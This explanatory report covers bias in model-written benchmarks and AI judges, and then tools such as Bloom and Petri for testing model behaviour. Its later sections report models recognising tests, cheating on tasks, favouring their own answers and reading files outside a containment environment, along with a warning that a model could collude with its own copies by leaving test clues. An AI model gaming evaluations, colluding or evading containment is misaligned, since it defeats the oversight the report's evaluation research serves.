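A large programme can follow the rule. If it has 3,000 candidates a year and adds ten unscored items to each exam, it gets 300 answers for each of 100 new items. A programme with 200 candidates can't collect that many, but it can have an expert examine every item that strong candidates missed, then remove the faulty ones before it releases the results.

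## Measuring whether a test favours its author or related models

A benchmark can rank the model that wrote it too high even when every item looks sound. To measure this effect, researchers have to separate what a model gains by writing the test from the model's ability and the test's difficulty.

### The cross-test

In a cross-test, each model writes a test and takes all the tests. Suppose models A and B each write 200 dosing items, and pharmacists write another 200 without AI.

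| | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's test | 84 | 78 | +6 |
| B's test | 70 | 76 | −6 |
| Human-written test | 75 | 76 | −1 |

Each author leads by 6 points on its own test, so the average home advantage is 6 points. B's test is harder, but that doesn't affect the result, because each lead compares two models on the same items. A difference in ability doesn't affect it either. If A scored 3 points higher on both tests, it would lead by 9 on its own test and trail by 3 on B's, and the average home advantage would still be 6. With more than two models, the average home advantage is the models' average score on their own tests minus their average score on one another's.

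Finding how the 6 points divide between the authors requires the human-written test as well as the two model-written ones. On the human-written test, B leads A by 1 point. A leads by 6 on its own test, so that test favours A by 7 points. B leads by 6 on its own test, so that test favours B by 5.

These figures depend on which 200 items each author happened to write. If A alone is right on a share *a* of *n* items, and B alone on a share *b*, the standard error of the lead is

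√((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*)

Suppose that on A's test, A alone is right on 28 items and B alone on 16, and that the models disagree equally often on the other tests. The standard error of each lead is then about 3.3 points. The home advantage is 6 ± 4.6 points at the 95% level, with a smaller error because it averages two tests. The comparisons with the human-written test have wider margins, at 7 ± 9.2 and 5 ± 9.2 points. With 200 items per test, the results therefore show that the tests favour their authors on average, but they don't establish that A's test favours A. Halving the margins would take about 800 items per test.

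A cross-test without a human anchor also fails to detect a weakness that both authors share. Suppose A and B are both poor at judging when the usual dose is wrong, and neither writes items about it, while candidate C is good at it. C scores 74 on both model-written tests, where A and B each average 77, so C looks like the weakest of the three. On the human-written test, C scores 80 and comes first. The home advantage of A and B stays at 6 points because an omission that helps both equally cancels out.

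Making C a third author could add confusion. If C's test includes judgement items, C will lead on it by a wide margin, and without a human anchor that lead will look like self-bias.

### Three models that each ranked themselves first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, ran a version of the cross-test at Google and ETH Zurich. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each of six translation directions: from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts, and the author of each text scored the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the scores to ranks, with 1 as the best, and calculated

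bias = the rank a model gives itself − the average rank the other models give it

A negative number means a model ranks itself better than its peers rank it. The table shows averages for the four directions into English.

| Model ranked | By Gemini | By GPT | By Claude | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

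The ranks are low because tied models apparently share the better rank. Each model ranked itself first, even Claude, which both of the others ranked last. In the results for individual languages, the only exception was Gemini, which showed no bias on Kurdish texts.

The formula measures each model's bias against the other models' rankings, which are biased too. Suppose the three translators are equally good. Gemini fairly ranks them all joint first, while GPT and Claude each put themselves first and the others joint second. Gemini then gives itself a 1 and receives a 2 from both peers, so it appears to have a bias of −1. Some of the bias the table shows for one model may therefore belong to another.

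To separate writing from judging, Xu and colleagues used an independent translation metric to score translations of the models' texts. They also had the models judge translations of human-written texts.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

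They conclude that the two biases compound, but the figures only partly support this. Writing and judging together produced more bias than writing alone for all three models, but less than judging alone for Gemini and GPT. Judging seems to have been the larger source of bias, though the rows aren't strictly comparable because the human-written texts were different texts.

Part of the writing effect came from asking models to supply a reference translation along with each text. Models that had to do both wrote texts they could translate better, apparently because they avoided material they couldn't translate. Gemini's error score on its own Bemba texts was 8.49 when it wrote only the text and 2.73 when it wrote both. But the bias persisted even when the models wrote only the texts.

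Xu and colleagues trace the rest to repetitive writing. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeats a single word more than 50 times, and Gemini translated the whole string as "various other activities". When translating Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts, the models usually kept the repetition, but Gemini did so less often (81% of the time) than GPT (87%) or Claude (95%).

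Repetitive texts can't fully explain the writing bias, since GPT had the largest bias but few such texts. Broader similarity among a model's texts may matter more. The researchers compared the 50 texts from each model that were most similar to its other texts with the 50 that were least similar. In the least similar texts, the writing bias was smaller for Gemini (−0.170, down from −0.240) and GPT (−0.195, down from −0.296), and it disappeared for Claude. When the models also judged the translations, choosing varied texts made almost no difference to GPT's bias.

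The researchers chose languages with little training data because bias was hard to measure elsewhere. On translations from Chinese to English, all three models received close to full marks, which left little room for favouritism to show. The results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias in English. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the bias was no larger than 0.15 in either direction. In a second experiment, the models wrote and judged chatbot questions. Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias in English, but GPT's was −0.205, about the same as its −0.218 in Bemba.

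A biased test can still be useful for comparing other models. All three authors ranked the same three open-source models in the same order. Their bias mattered most when they compared themselves with close rivals.

### Tests with little or no home advantage

Other researchers have looked for the same effect and found little. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes ATAD, a system in which three copies of one model build a test of reasoning about text. The first copy writes a passage with a flaw, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest, and the second checks that the item is clear and fair. The third tries to solve the item, and if it succeeds, the first writes a harder version. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each built a 700-item test, and 12 models took all four.

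For each test, the researchers subtracted the average accuracy of unrelated models from the average accuracy of the author's family. They report differences of −0.53 points for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, +2.00 for Claude and −0.57 for Llama. The top scorer on each test came from outside the author's family. They conclude that ATAD gives no family an advantage.

This subtraction mixes bias with ability, because a family with one weak member has a low average on every test, whoever wrote it. The reported values also don't match the final scores elsewhere in the paper, which give +13.9 for GPT and −9.1 for Claude under the same formula. Applying the cross-test to those scores avoids mixing bias with ability. The four authors averaged 57.9% on their own tests and 58.3% on one another's, so the home advantage was about −0.5 points, which agrees with the researchers' conclusion.

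But ATAD mostly keeps items that a copy of the author has failed, and such a filter works against the author, as it worked against the models that selected sentences for M-GATE. Yoa and colleagues also give scores on the first version of each item, before any copy tried to solve it. On these versions, the authors averaged 89.5% on their own tests and 87.9% on one another's, an advantage of 1.6 points. The difference between this and the final result could be partly chance, but it is in the direction the filter would produce. The final result may therefore combine a small advantage from writing the items with a small disadvantage from selecting them.

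In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each write about 600 code-completion items. Nine newer models took the test, six of them from the same families as the three that wrote it. The researchers ran each answer against hidden checks to see whether it worked. They then used a regression to predict whether a model would pass an item, controlling for the model, the author's family, programming language, task type and answer length. Sharing a family with the item's author had a "small and not statistically significant" effect. They don't report the size of the effect or a margin of error, so a reader can't tell how large an advantage the data rule out.

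They also ranked the nine models separately on each author's items, and the rankings correlated at 0.91 or more. A correlation that high doesn't rule out bias. If a model rises two places on a test written by a related model, and the two models it passes each drop one, the correlation is still 0.95.

Chou and colleagues could not run a cross-test on AutoCodeBench, since only DeepSeek models built it. They suspected that this favoured DeepSeek and tried to offset the advantage by having a small DeepSeek model remove the easy problems. They checked for bias only in the filtering step, where DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the problems and removed faulty ones. On 3,600 problems in six programming languages, this filtering raised DeepSeek-R1's own score by 7.5 points, only slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (7.0) and o3's (6.8). DeepSeek-V3 gained 5.9 points.

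In *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of the rules for matching software versions, models from three developers proposed 60 items each, and two programs determined every answer without using a model. No model did significantly better on its own family's items. Gemini did significantly worse, scoring 70.0% on its own family's items and 83.9% on the others', but its family's items may have been harder for every model. The samples were also small. At scores of around 80%, a comparison of 60 items with 120 has a margin of error of about 12 points. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's items than on the others', so the difference was not significant.

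### Why the results disagree

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the disagreement. In the three programming tests, running code produced or checked the answers, so the model that wrote the test could gain little from repeating errors in the answer key, and there was no judge to favour it. The translation study had no answer key, and its largest effects came from judging. In the SILENCER experiments, the model that wrote the test also set the key, and wrong keys caused most of the self-bias.

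The near-zero results all come from languages that models write fluently, such as English and common programming languages. Models' texts in these languages have fewer quirks that only the model that wrote them handles well, so the results are weak evidence about a licensing exam in Aymara, which models write less fluently.

The studies also measured different things. Ranks don't show how large a difference is, so a bias of −0.26 ranks can't be converted into points on a test. Some studies checked whether a test favoured the model that wrote it, and others checked whether it favoured that model's whole family, whose members may share only some of its habits. In DevBench, the models that wrote the tests were at least a generation older than the models being tested. A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the sample was small.

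Shared training data could produce a near-zero result even if the test is flawed. If many models have learned from the same texts, or from one another's answers, the quirks of the test's author will also help its rivals. The author's advantage then shrinks, but the test still overstates what all of them can do. Chou and colleagues similarly warn that distillation between families, in which one model learns from another's outputs, makes bias harder to measure.

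Comparing a model-written test with human questions and scoring can reveal such a problem. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used models to write questions that check whether a long report covers the important facts about its topic. They ranked report-writing systems with these questions and again with questions written by people. The two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.734, so they put about 87% of pairs of systems in the same order. The correlation fell to 0.505, or about 75% of pairs, when the comparison ranking used human scoring as well as human questions.

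Even a high correlation with an anchor can mislead if the comparison includes weak systems that any test would rank last. The same researchers cite an earlier comparison in which the correlation between human and automatic rankings was 0.89 for 75 systems but only 0.51 for the best 20. The models in DevBench range from GPT-5.4 Nano to GPT-5.5, so the weaker ones may explain part of the agreement between its test authors.

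### AI judges and their own answers

When questions are too open-ended for an answer key, developers often use an AI judge, which can favour its own model's answers regardless of who wrote the questions. Comparing scores alone can't prove this bias, because that model's answers may be better.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate the two. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and logical correctness. Three people also rated each answer. The researchers fitted this equation for each judge, with a further adjustment for each quality:

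judge's score = the judge's general leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ is self-bias, or how much the judge overrates its own answers, and λ is family bias, or how much it overrates answers from related models. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the judge is otherwise neither lenient nor strict. An answer that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another developer's model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

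The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed self-bias. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on whether they kept to the supplied text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, but they mattered because the models' scores were close. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and self-bias of about that size was enough to change which ranked first.

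Errors in the human ratings could account for some of this. If people miss part of what makes a good answer better, the equation will count a strong model's real quality as self-bias. That would fit the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured itself despite being one of the weaker models. The results also held when the researchers replaced the human ratings with ratings from judges in other model families.

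*Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines another possible cause, a judge's preference for familiar wording. In a similar analysis, it controls for the probability the judge assigns to each answer's words and checks whether the family effect changes.

Judge models seem to favour their own answers less when they have facts to check. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted a false claim in the source passages for each of 300 questions. In one set, a 48% rise in basketball attendance became 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, then judged every answer against the originals without being told what had changed. For each answer, the researchers compared the verdict of the model that wrote it with the average verdict of the other two. Because each comparison concerned a single answer, differences in quality between answers could not distort it.

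When an answer repeated the false claim, the model that wrote it caught the error on average 0.5 percentage points less often than the other judges did, with an interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. Gemini caught errors in its own answers 6.0 points more often than the other judges did, but it was also the strictest judge of GPT's and Grok's answers. Averaging over all three models cancels such differences in strictness.

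One gap remained in answers that avoided the planted claim, where the author's own judge was 4.3 points less likely than the other judges to report any error. Selvam and Ghosh don't regard this as leniency, because their labels covered only the planted claim, while the judges were looking for any error. They had people review 25 cases in which a judge had reported an error in such an answer, and none was a clear false alarm. But that finding could also be evidence of leniency, because if the other judges' extra reports were mostly correct, the author's own judge was missing real errors.

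### Models that learned from the judge

Training can also cause favouritism, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied in *Preference Leakage*. When one model supplies the training answers for a second model, the student, and then judges it, the judge may prefer the student's answers because they imitate its own style and format. This preference leakage can also arise if the judge is derived from the model that supplied the answers, or if the two belong to the same model family.

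Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, so copies of the same model differed only in their teacher, the model whose answers they were trained on. Pairs of these copies answered two standard sets of questions, and both of their teachers judged which copy had done better.

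For each student, the researchers took its win rate with its own teacher as judge, subtracted the average of its win rates with the two judges, and divided by that average. They averaged the two students' results to get the score. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

The scores ranged from −1.5% to 37.1%. The highest is equivalent to a student winning about 69% of the time with one judge and 31% with the other. Averaged over the two question sets, pairs that included Gemini scored between 16% and 28%, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero. GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar preferences, in which case changing the judge would make little difference even if both judges overrated both students.

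The effect was strongest in the smallest student models and grew with the share of the teacher model's answers in the training data. It is hard to detect in commercial models because most developers don't disclose what they trained on, so choosing a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee that the judge is independent.

These results concern judges, and less is known about related models and test items. The study of over 350 models showed that models from one company tend to make the same mistakes, so a student could gain points by sharing its teacher's errors in the answer key. In DevBench and *SemVerBench*, models related to the test's author had no clear advantage. In ATAD, model families averaged 50.1% on tests written by one of their own members and 48.5% on the others. None of these studies trained a student on an author's outputs and then gave it that author's test, so they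 don't show how much of an advantage a student inherits. They also don't show whether a model can recognise a relative's items and exploit this, for instance by guessing which option the relative would have marked correct.

The student models from the *Preference Leakage* study would suit a direct experiment. GPT-4o and Gemini could each write a test, and copies of Mistral trained by each of them could take both tests and a human-written one. Since the copies differ only in their teacher, any advantage they had on their own teacher's test would have to come from the training. Using computed answer keys would show whether that advantage remains when the students can't gain from wrong answers in the key.

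### What to report

A developer can present the evidence in one table. This one uses the results for models A and B.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who did what | A and B each wrote one test; pharmacists wrote the third; a program scored all three |
| Known relationships | A and B have different developers; neither developer discloses whether it trained on other models' outputs |
| Answer keys | Formulas or dated drug guides; for judgement items, two pharmacists working separately |
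| Selection of items | No candidate model helped to choose or filter items |
| Language and range of scores | English; 70 to 84, so no ceiling |
| Average home advantage | 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11) |
| A's test against the human anchor | Favours A by 7 points (−2 to 16) |
| B's test against the human anchor | Favours B by 5 points (−4 to 14) |
| AI judge | None |
| Conclusion | The tests favour their authors on average; 200 items are too few to say by how much each does |

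The developer should also publish the full grid of scores so that others can repeat the calculation. If an AI judge scores the answers, the table should also include the judge's relationship to each candidate, an unrelated judge's scores for the same answers, and human ratings of a sample. If the developer has no human-written test, the two anchor rows should read "not measured".

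## Testing model behaviour with scenarios written by models

A chatbot that can give the correct dose of every drug is still dangerous if it changes its answer whenever a doctor sounds annoyed. Developers therefore test chatbots for tendencies such as flattery, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, as well as for knowledge. Models write many of these tests too. About 45% of AI safety benchmarks contained model-written questions, according to a 2024 estimate.

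### Tests without an answer key

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for a dose and it correctly answers 5 mg. The nurse replies that 10 mg has always worked, and the chatbot agrees. Most people would call that flattery. But if the nurse adds that a specialist chose the higher dose for this patient, some pharmacists would think the chatbot was right to reconsider, and others would not. No formula or drug guide can settle that disagreement, so whoever writes the scenario has to decide what counts as flattery, and the chatbot is graded against that decision.

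A mistaken idea of the behaviour being tested is harder to find than a factual error in a scenario, such as a wrong dose. If an author model treats flattery mainly as compliments, it will write scenarios that invite compliments. A chatbot that never praises anyone but gives way whenever a user disputes a dose will pass. An AI judge that treats flattery the same way will score the conversations consistently, and people who review the scenarios one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

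The result also depends on how strongly the scenarios encourage bad behaviour. A chatbot might give in during 2% of polite conversations and 60% of those where the user threatens to complain. An author can produce any figure in between by changing the mix, and few developers know how often real users make such threats.

### Questions about what a model would do

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that a model could quickly write tests of model behaviour. They generated 154 datasets, with varying amounts of human effort. For the simplest, they told a model to write yes/no questions. For the most complex, which tested gender stereotypes about occupations, the model wrote and filtered sentences in several stages. For the multiple-choice datasets on risks from advanced AI, the model wrote each question in one call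 and chose the option that showed the behaviour in another.

Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. On some traits they agreed with the model's labels more often than with labels in human-written datasets. The tests also produced new findings. Larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer back to them (sycophancy) and expressed more desire to gain resources and preserve their goals. More training on human feedback made models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

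Agreement on labels is weaker evidence than it sounds. One question asks whether the AI will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without humans double-checking it, and the answer labelled power-seeking is an eager yes. A crowdworker can confirm that this answer fits the description of power-seeking, but that doesn't establish that a model that picks it would try to gain power, or that the questions cover the main ways of doing so.

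A 2024 reanalysis covered 16 of the datasets, which contained about 24,500 questions, roughly a third of them written by people. If the human-written and model-written questions on a trait measured the same thing, a model should choose the labelled option about equally often in both. The average gap was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. A developer using only one of these sets would have thought Haiku either fairly cautious or alarming, depending on who wrote the questions.

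Neither the model-written nor the human-written set can be assumed to measure the trait accurately. Some model-written options contained hints, including one marked "DON'T PICK THIS". Other entries had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. The human-written questions sometimes had up to eight options, while the model-written ones had two, so a model that chose at random would show less of the trait on the human-written set.

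The reanalysis also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted. It is unclear whether the 88% was calculated with corrected keys. If it wasn't, the true figure is 12%, and the gap with the human-written questions shrinks from 63 points to 13 and changes direction.

An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, gave the model-written questions an average quality score of 8.1 out of 10, against 7.2 for the human-written ones. The judge and the model that wrote the questions came from different developers, and the researchers spot-checked the scores. But the judge's instructions favoured questions that put the model in a realistic situation over those that simply asked for its preferences. The scores therefore reflect one view of what makes a good question, and they don't measure how well either set predicts what a model will do.

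When the researchers had newer models write fresh questions, the gap in responses fell to two or three points. They had first extracted the topics of the human-written questions and told the models to write about those. The new questions matched the human ones partly because they covered the same topics, so they would also have missed any topic the human ones left out. The researchers dropped the topic instructions from their final datasets because the human questions didn't cover every topic of interest.

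Their most useful check doesn't need a set of human-written questions. They told a model to answer each question first in the most power-seeking way it could, and then in the least. A question that gets the same answer both times can't reveal the trait. Many questions about self-awareness failed this check because the answer meant to show a lack of self-awareness was something like a love of spicy food, which models wouldn't choose even when told to.

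### Bloom, stage by stage

A model can say that it would refuse power and still take it when an opportunity arises, so newer tests put the model in a situation and record what it does. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool that builds such tests from a description of a behaviour, with or without examples. One of their behaviours is delusional sycophancy, in which a chatbot encourages a user's fantastical beliefs. The tool works in four stages:

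1. Understanding: a model reads the description and any examples, then writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
2. Ideation: a model writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a user and a system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation). In one scenario, the user might believe they can communicate telepathically with their pet.
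3. Rollout: a model plays the user, and any software tools the scenario needs, in a conversation with the model under test. It adapts to the replies until it draws out the behaviour or runs out of turns.
4. Judgment: an AI judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and can also score other qualities, such as how realistic the conversation was. Another judge then writes a report on the whole set.

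The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours this way, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role except the model under test. A misunderstanding in the first stage could therefore pass through the scenarios and conversations into the scores, with no other model checking for it.

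To check the tool, the researchers needed models whose tendencies they already knew, so they used system prompts to give Claude models ten odd habits, such as flattery, growing ever more cheerful, or defending the moral worth of objects. They hid those prompts from the model playing the user and from the judge, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its normal version. The scores clearly separated the two for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read those transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

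This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong habit, but weak evidence that the description of the habit was right. The researchers gave the altered models the same description of the behaviour that they gave Bloom. If that description had reduced flattery to compliments, the altered model would have given compliments, Bloom would have looked for compliments, and it would have separated the altered model from the normal one perfectly. The altered models also showed the behaviour blatantly, and a tendency that appears in one conversation in fifty would be much harder to distinguish from the normal model's behaviour.

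The researchers also scored 40 transcripts themselves, covering 12 behaviours. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Opus 4.1's and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With 40 transcripts, the margin of error on 0.86 is about 0.75 to 0.92. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so a judge that added two points to every score would keep its correlation while pushing many harmless conversations past the threshold of 7. The researchers checked for this kind of problem and found that Opus and people agreed best on very low and very high scores, which matter most for a threshold.

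They point out, however, that they refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with other judges therefore favours these two and doesn't show that Claude models are naturally better judges. Claude models, particularly Sonnet 4, were also more consistent than GPT-5 when judging the same transcript five times, but, as with answer keys, consistency doesn't prove accuracy.

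### How the writer and the simulated user change the result

Gupta and colleagues had different models write 100 political questions each from the same instructions. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. Letting the model search the web also made the questions largely neutral, while giving it politically charged examples produced charged questions on both sides. Tests of political bias written by different models would therefore differ in how slanted their questions were, even if the developers gave the same instructions.

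The choice of model to simulate the user mattered at least as much. The researchers kept the scenarios and the judge fixed and had four models take turns playing the user with three of the altered models. For the habit of growing more cheerful, the gap between the altered and normal versions was about 6 points with most of the simulated users, but 1 point with GPT-5. A developer who had used only GPT-5 could easily have concluded that the altered model was normal. Opus 4.1 brought out the habits best in these three models, but it had also written the scenarios and judged the results, so part of its advantage may come from working with its own material. The researchers had the impression that GPT-5 was better at simulating complex technical settings.

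Changing a test's settings can change how it ranks models. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models under several settings on a test of whether models favour themselves when they should be neutral. They report the agreement between rankings as Kendall's *W*, which converts to an average correlation between pairs of rankings. That correlation was about 0.58 when they varied the number of examples, 0.51 when they varied the length of the conversations, and only 0.17 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly every setting, so that finding is fairly reliable, but the order of the other three models is not.

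Some of this variation is inherent in tools that make up details during a test. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that when a model invents the documents, the user's replies and the surrounding software anew for each run, two runs of the same scenario aren't the same test. A fixed script would prevent this, but it couldn't follow up on an unexpected answer. Bloom offers fixed prompts for single-question tests, which have no follow-up.

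### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a driving test, a test of a model's behaviour shouldn't be recognisable as a test, because the developer wants to learn how the model behaves with real users. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to one simulated user, "I think you're testing me". Fortune (2025) reported that such remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Gupta and colleagues found recurring remarks of this kind from four of their 16 models (three Claude models and Grok 4).

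Much of the work on this problem concerns Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, unlike Bloom, which measures one chosen behaviour in depth. An auditor model receives a short instruction, such as "give the model under test a chance to cover up a fraud", then plays the user and simulates the tools. A judge model then scores the transcript.

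Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Some are inherent in the scenario. For example, a test of whether a model abuses authority has to give it unusual authority. Others are accidental, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that gives contradictory results. To reduce the accidental clues, the researchers had a model check each of the auditor's messages and flag any that seemed unrealistic for rewriting. They also rewrote the instructions by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent.

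The researchers tested these changes on ten models, with auditors from two developers and judges from three. For Claude models, the rewritten instructions alone cut the rate of test recognition by a median of 21.7%, the checker alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These figures include only cases in which a model said it suspected a test.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers found that this was probably because some models never noticed the temptations, which now came later and among routine material. A lower misbehaviour score could therefore mean that a model had resisted temptation or that it had missed it. To tell which, a tester has to check whether the model read the relevant file or message.

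Giving the auditor real material makes its audits more realistic than asking it to invent better material does. In an experiment Anthropic described in March 2026, researchers gave the auditor system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real use. To measure realism, they showed a model one audit and one genuine transcript and asked which was real. The model chose the audit 4.6% of the time without the real material and 32.8% with it, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. Recognising an audit may have had little effect on cheating in these tests, but the model could still identify the audit about two times in three, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect.

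Petri's third version, from May 2026, has an add-on called Dish that builds on this idea. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes running the model under test in the software it ordinarily uses, with its real instructions and tools, while the auditor interacts with it as a user would. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that no AI lab would control the tool.

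Another approach has the model under test help write its own test. In *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, the auditor drafts a message, the model under test criticises its realism, and the auditor tries again. The model under test then picks the most realistic version. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, audits made this way beat genuine transcripts in comparisons of realism three times as often as before, though still less than half the time. The models also said they were being tested about half as often.

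The method relies on the candidate to report honestly what gives a test away. The researchers warn that a model could collude with other copies of itself by leaving in clues that its surroundings aren't real. A model from another developer could review the tests instead, and the researchers' early experiments suggest that other models also make the tests more realistic.

More realistic audits don't always find more misbehaviour. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for the two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that the audits became more gradual and less blatant. The Claude models may then have given in to pressure more easily, while GPT-5.5 may have met milder temptations. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing for more attempts instead, they found more concerning behaviour, but in less realistic conversations. A developer would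 therefore choose more attempts to find as many faults as possible, or more realism to estimate behaviour in ordinary use.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Tests therefore probably made that model look slightly better than it was. This doesn't hold for every model, because other researchers have linked less recognition of tests to less concerning behaviour in models from other developers.

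### Laboratories that test models with models

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model to debug its own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with bad intentions could have used that access to hide those intentions. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant because its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing safeguards, but did not describe them.

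*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* objects that this acknowledges the circularity without resolving it. The objection is fair insofar as the reassuring evidence came from tests the model had helped to repair. But an internal team also reviewed the reports on dangerous capabilities, and outside experts tested the model. Those checks would have been harder for the model to influence. The more ordinary danger, which Anthropic also mentions, is that hurried staff accept code changes they don't fully understand, which can spoil a test even without sabotage by the model.

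Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for them (September 2026) describes a main behaviour audit that began from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. The previous model, Claude Mythos 5, and a version of it without the usual safety training played the users to investigate the new model in about 4,100 sessions. Mythos 5 also scored the results on several dozen qualities.

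Using the previous model avoids having a model judge itself, though the two are still related. The company also tests for favouritism by giving a model the same transcripts with and without a statement that Claude wrote them. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by 0.1 points out of 10, the first clear bias since Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 showed no such bias, so favouritism probably didn't affect the September audit. The bias would matter if Mythos 5.1 judged its successor.

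An older model can also miss what a newer one can do. When Anthropic used earlier models to check its computer-use training tasks, those models missed some shortcuts that a stronger model could exploit. The company has since found that weaker models catch more of these shortcuts when given much more computing time.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the broader objection that agreement among evaluators from one model family may only reflect shared assumptions. Using auditors and judges from several developers, as Petri 2.0 does, would only partly address this, as the votes on answer keys showed.

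Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a near-final draft of the card's section on alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The model could compare the draft with many of the staff's internal discussions. It called the draft accurate but listed three omissions, including two observations from outside testers that staff had grouped with a reported incident. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed the testers' permission to describe those two observations and considered them less serious than the incident in the card. Anthropic had included a similar review in an earlier card.

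The review found specific gaps that staff then confirmed, but it checked the card against what staff already knew, so it couldn't reveal a behaviour that nobody had discussed. According to the same card, external evaluators, rather than the internal tests, uncovered recent incidents, including one in which the model read files outside the closed environment meant to contain it. The company says its audit has thin coverage of some areas, including long tasks, groups of cooperating models and languages other than English.

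The card also shows that counting a model's remarks about being tested can miss cases where it recognises a test but doesn't say so. Researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In one scenario, an early version of Mythos 5.1 supported a lonely user over many simulated months and behaved well throughout. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the descriptions referred to a scoring exercise. In other transcripts, the model seemed to regard the situation as a fake test and misbehaved anyway, so recognising a test doesn't always improve a score. The researchers looked mainly at transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so these cases don't show how common silent recognition is.

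### A procedure for the dosing adviser

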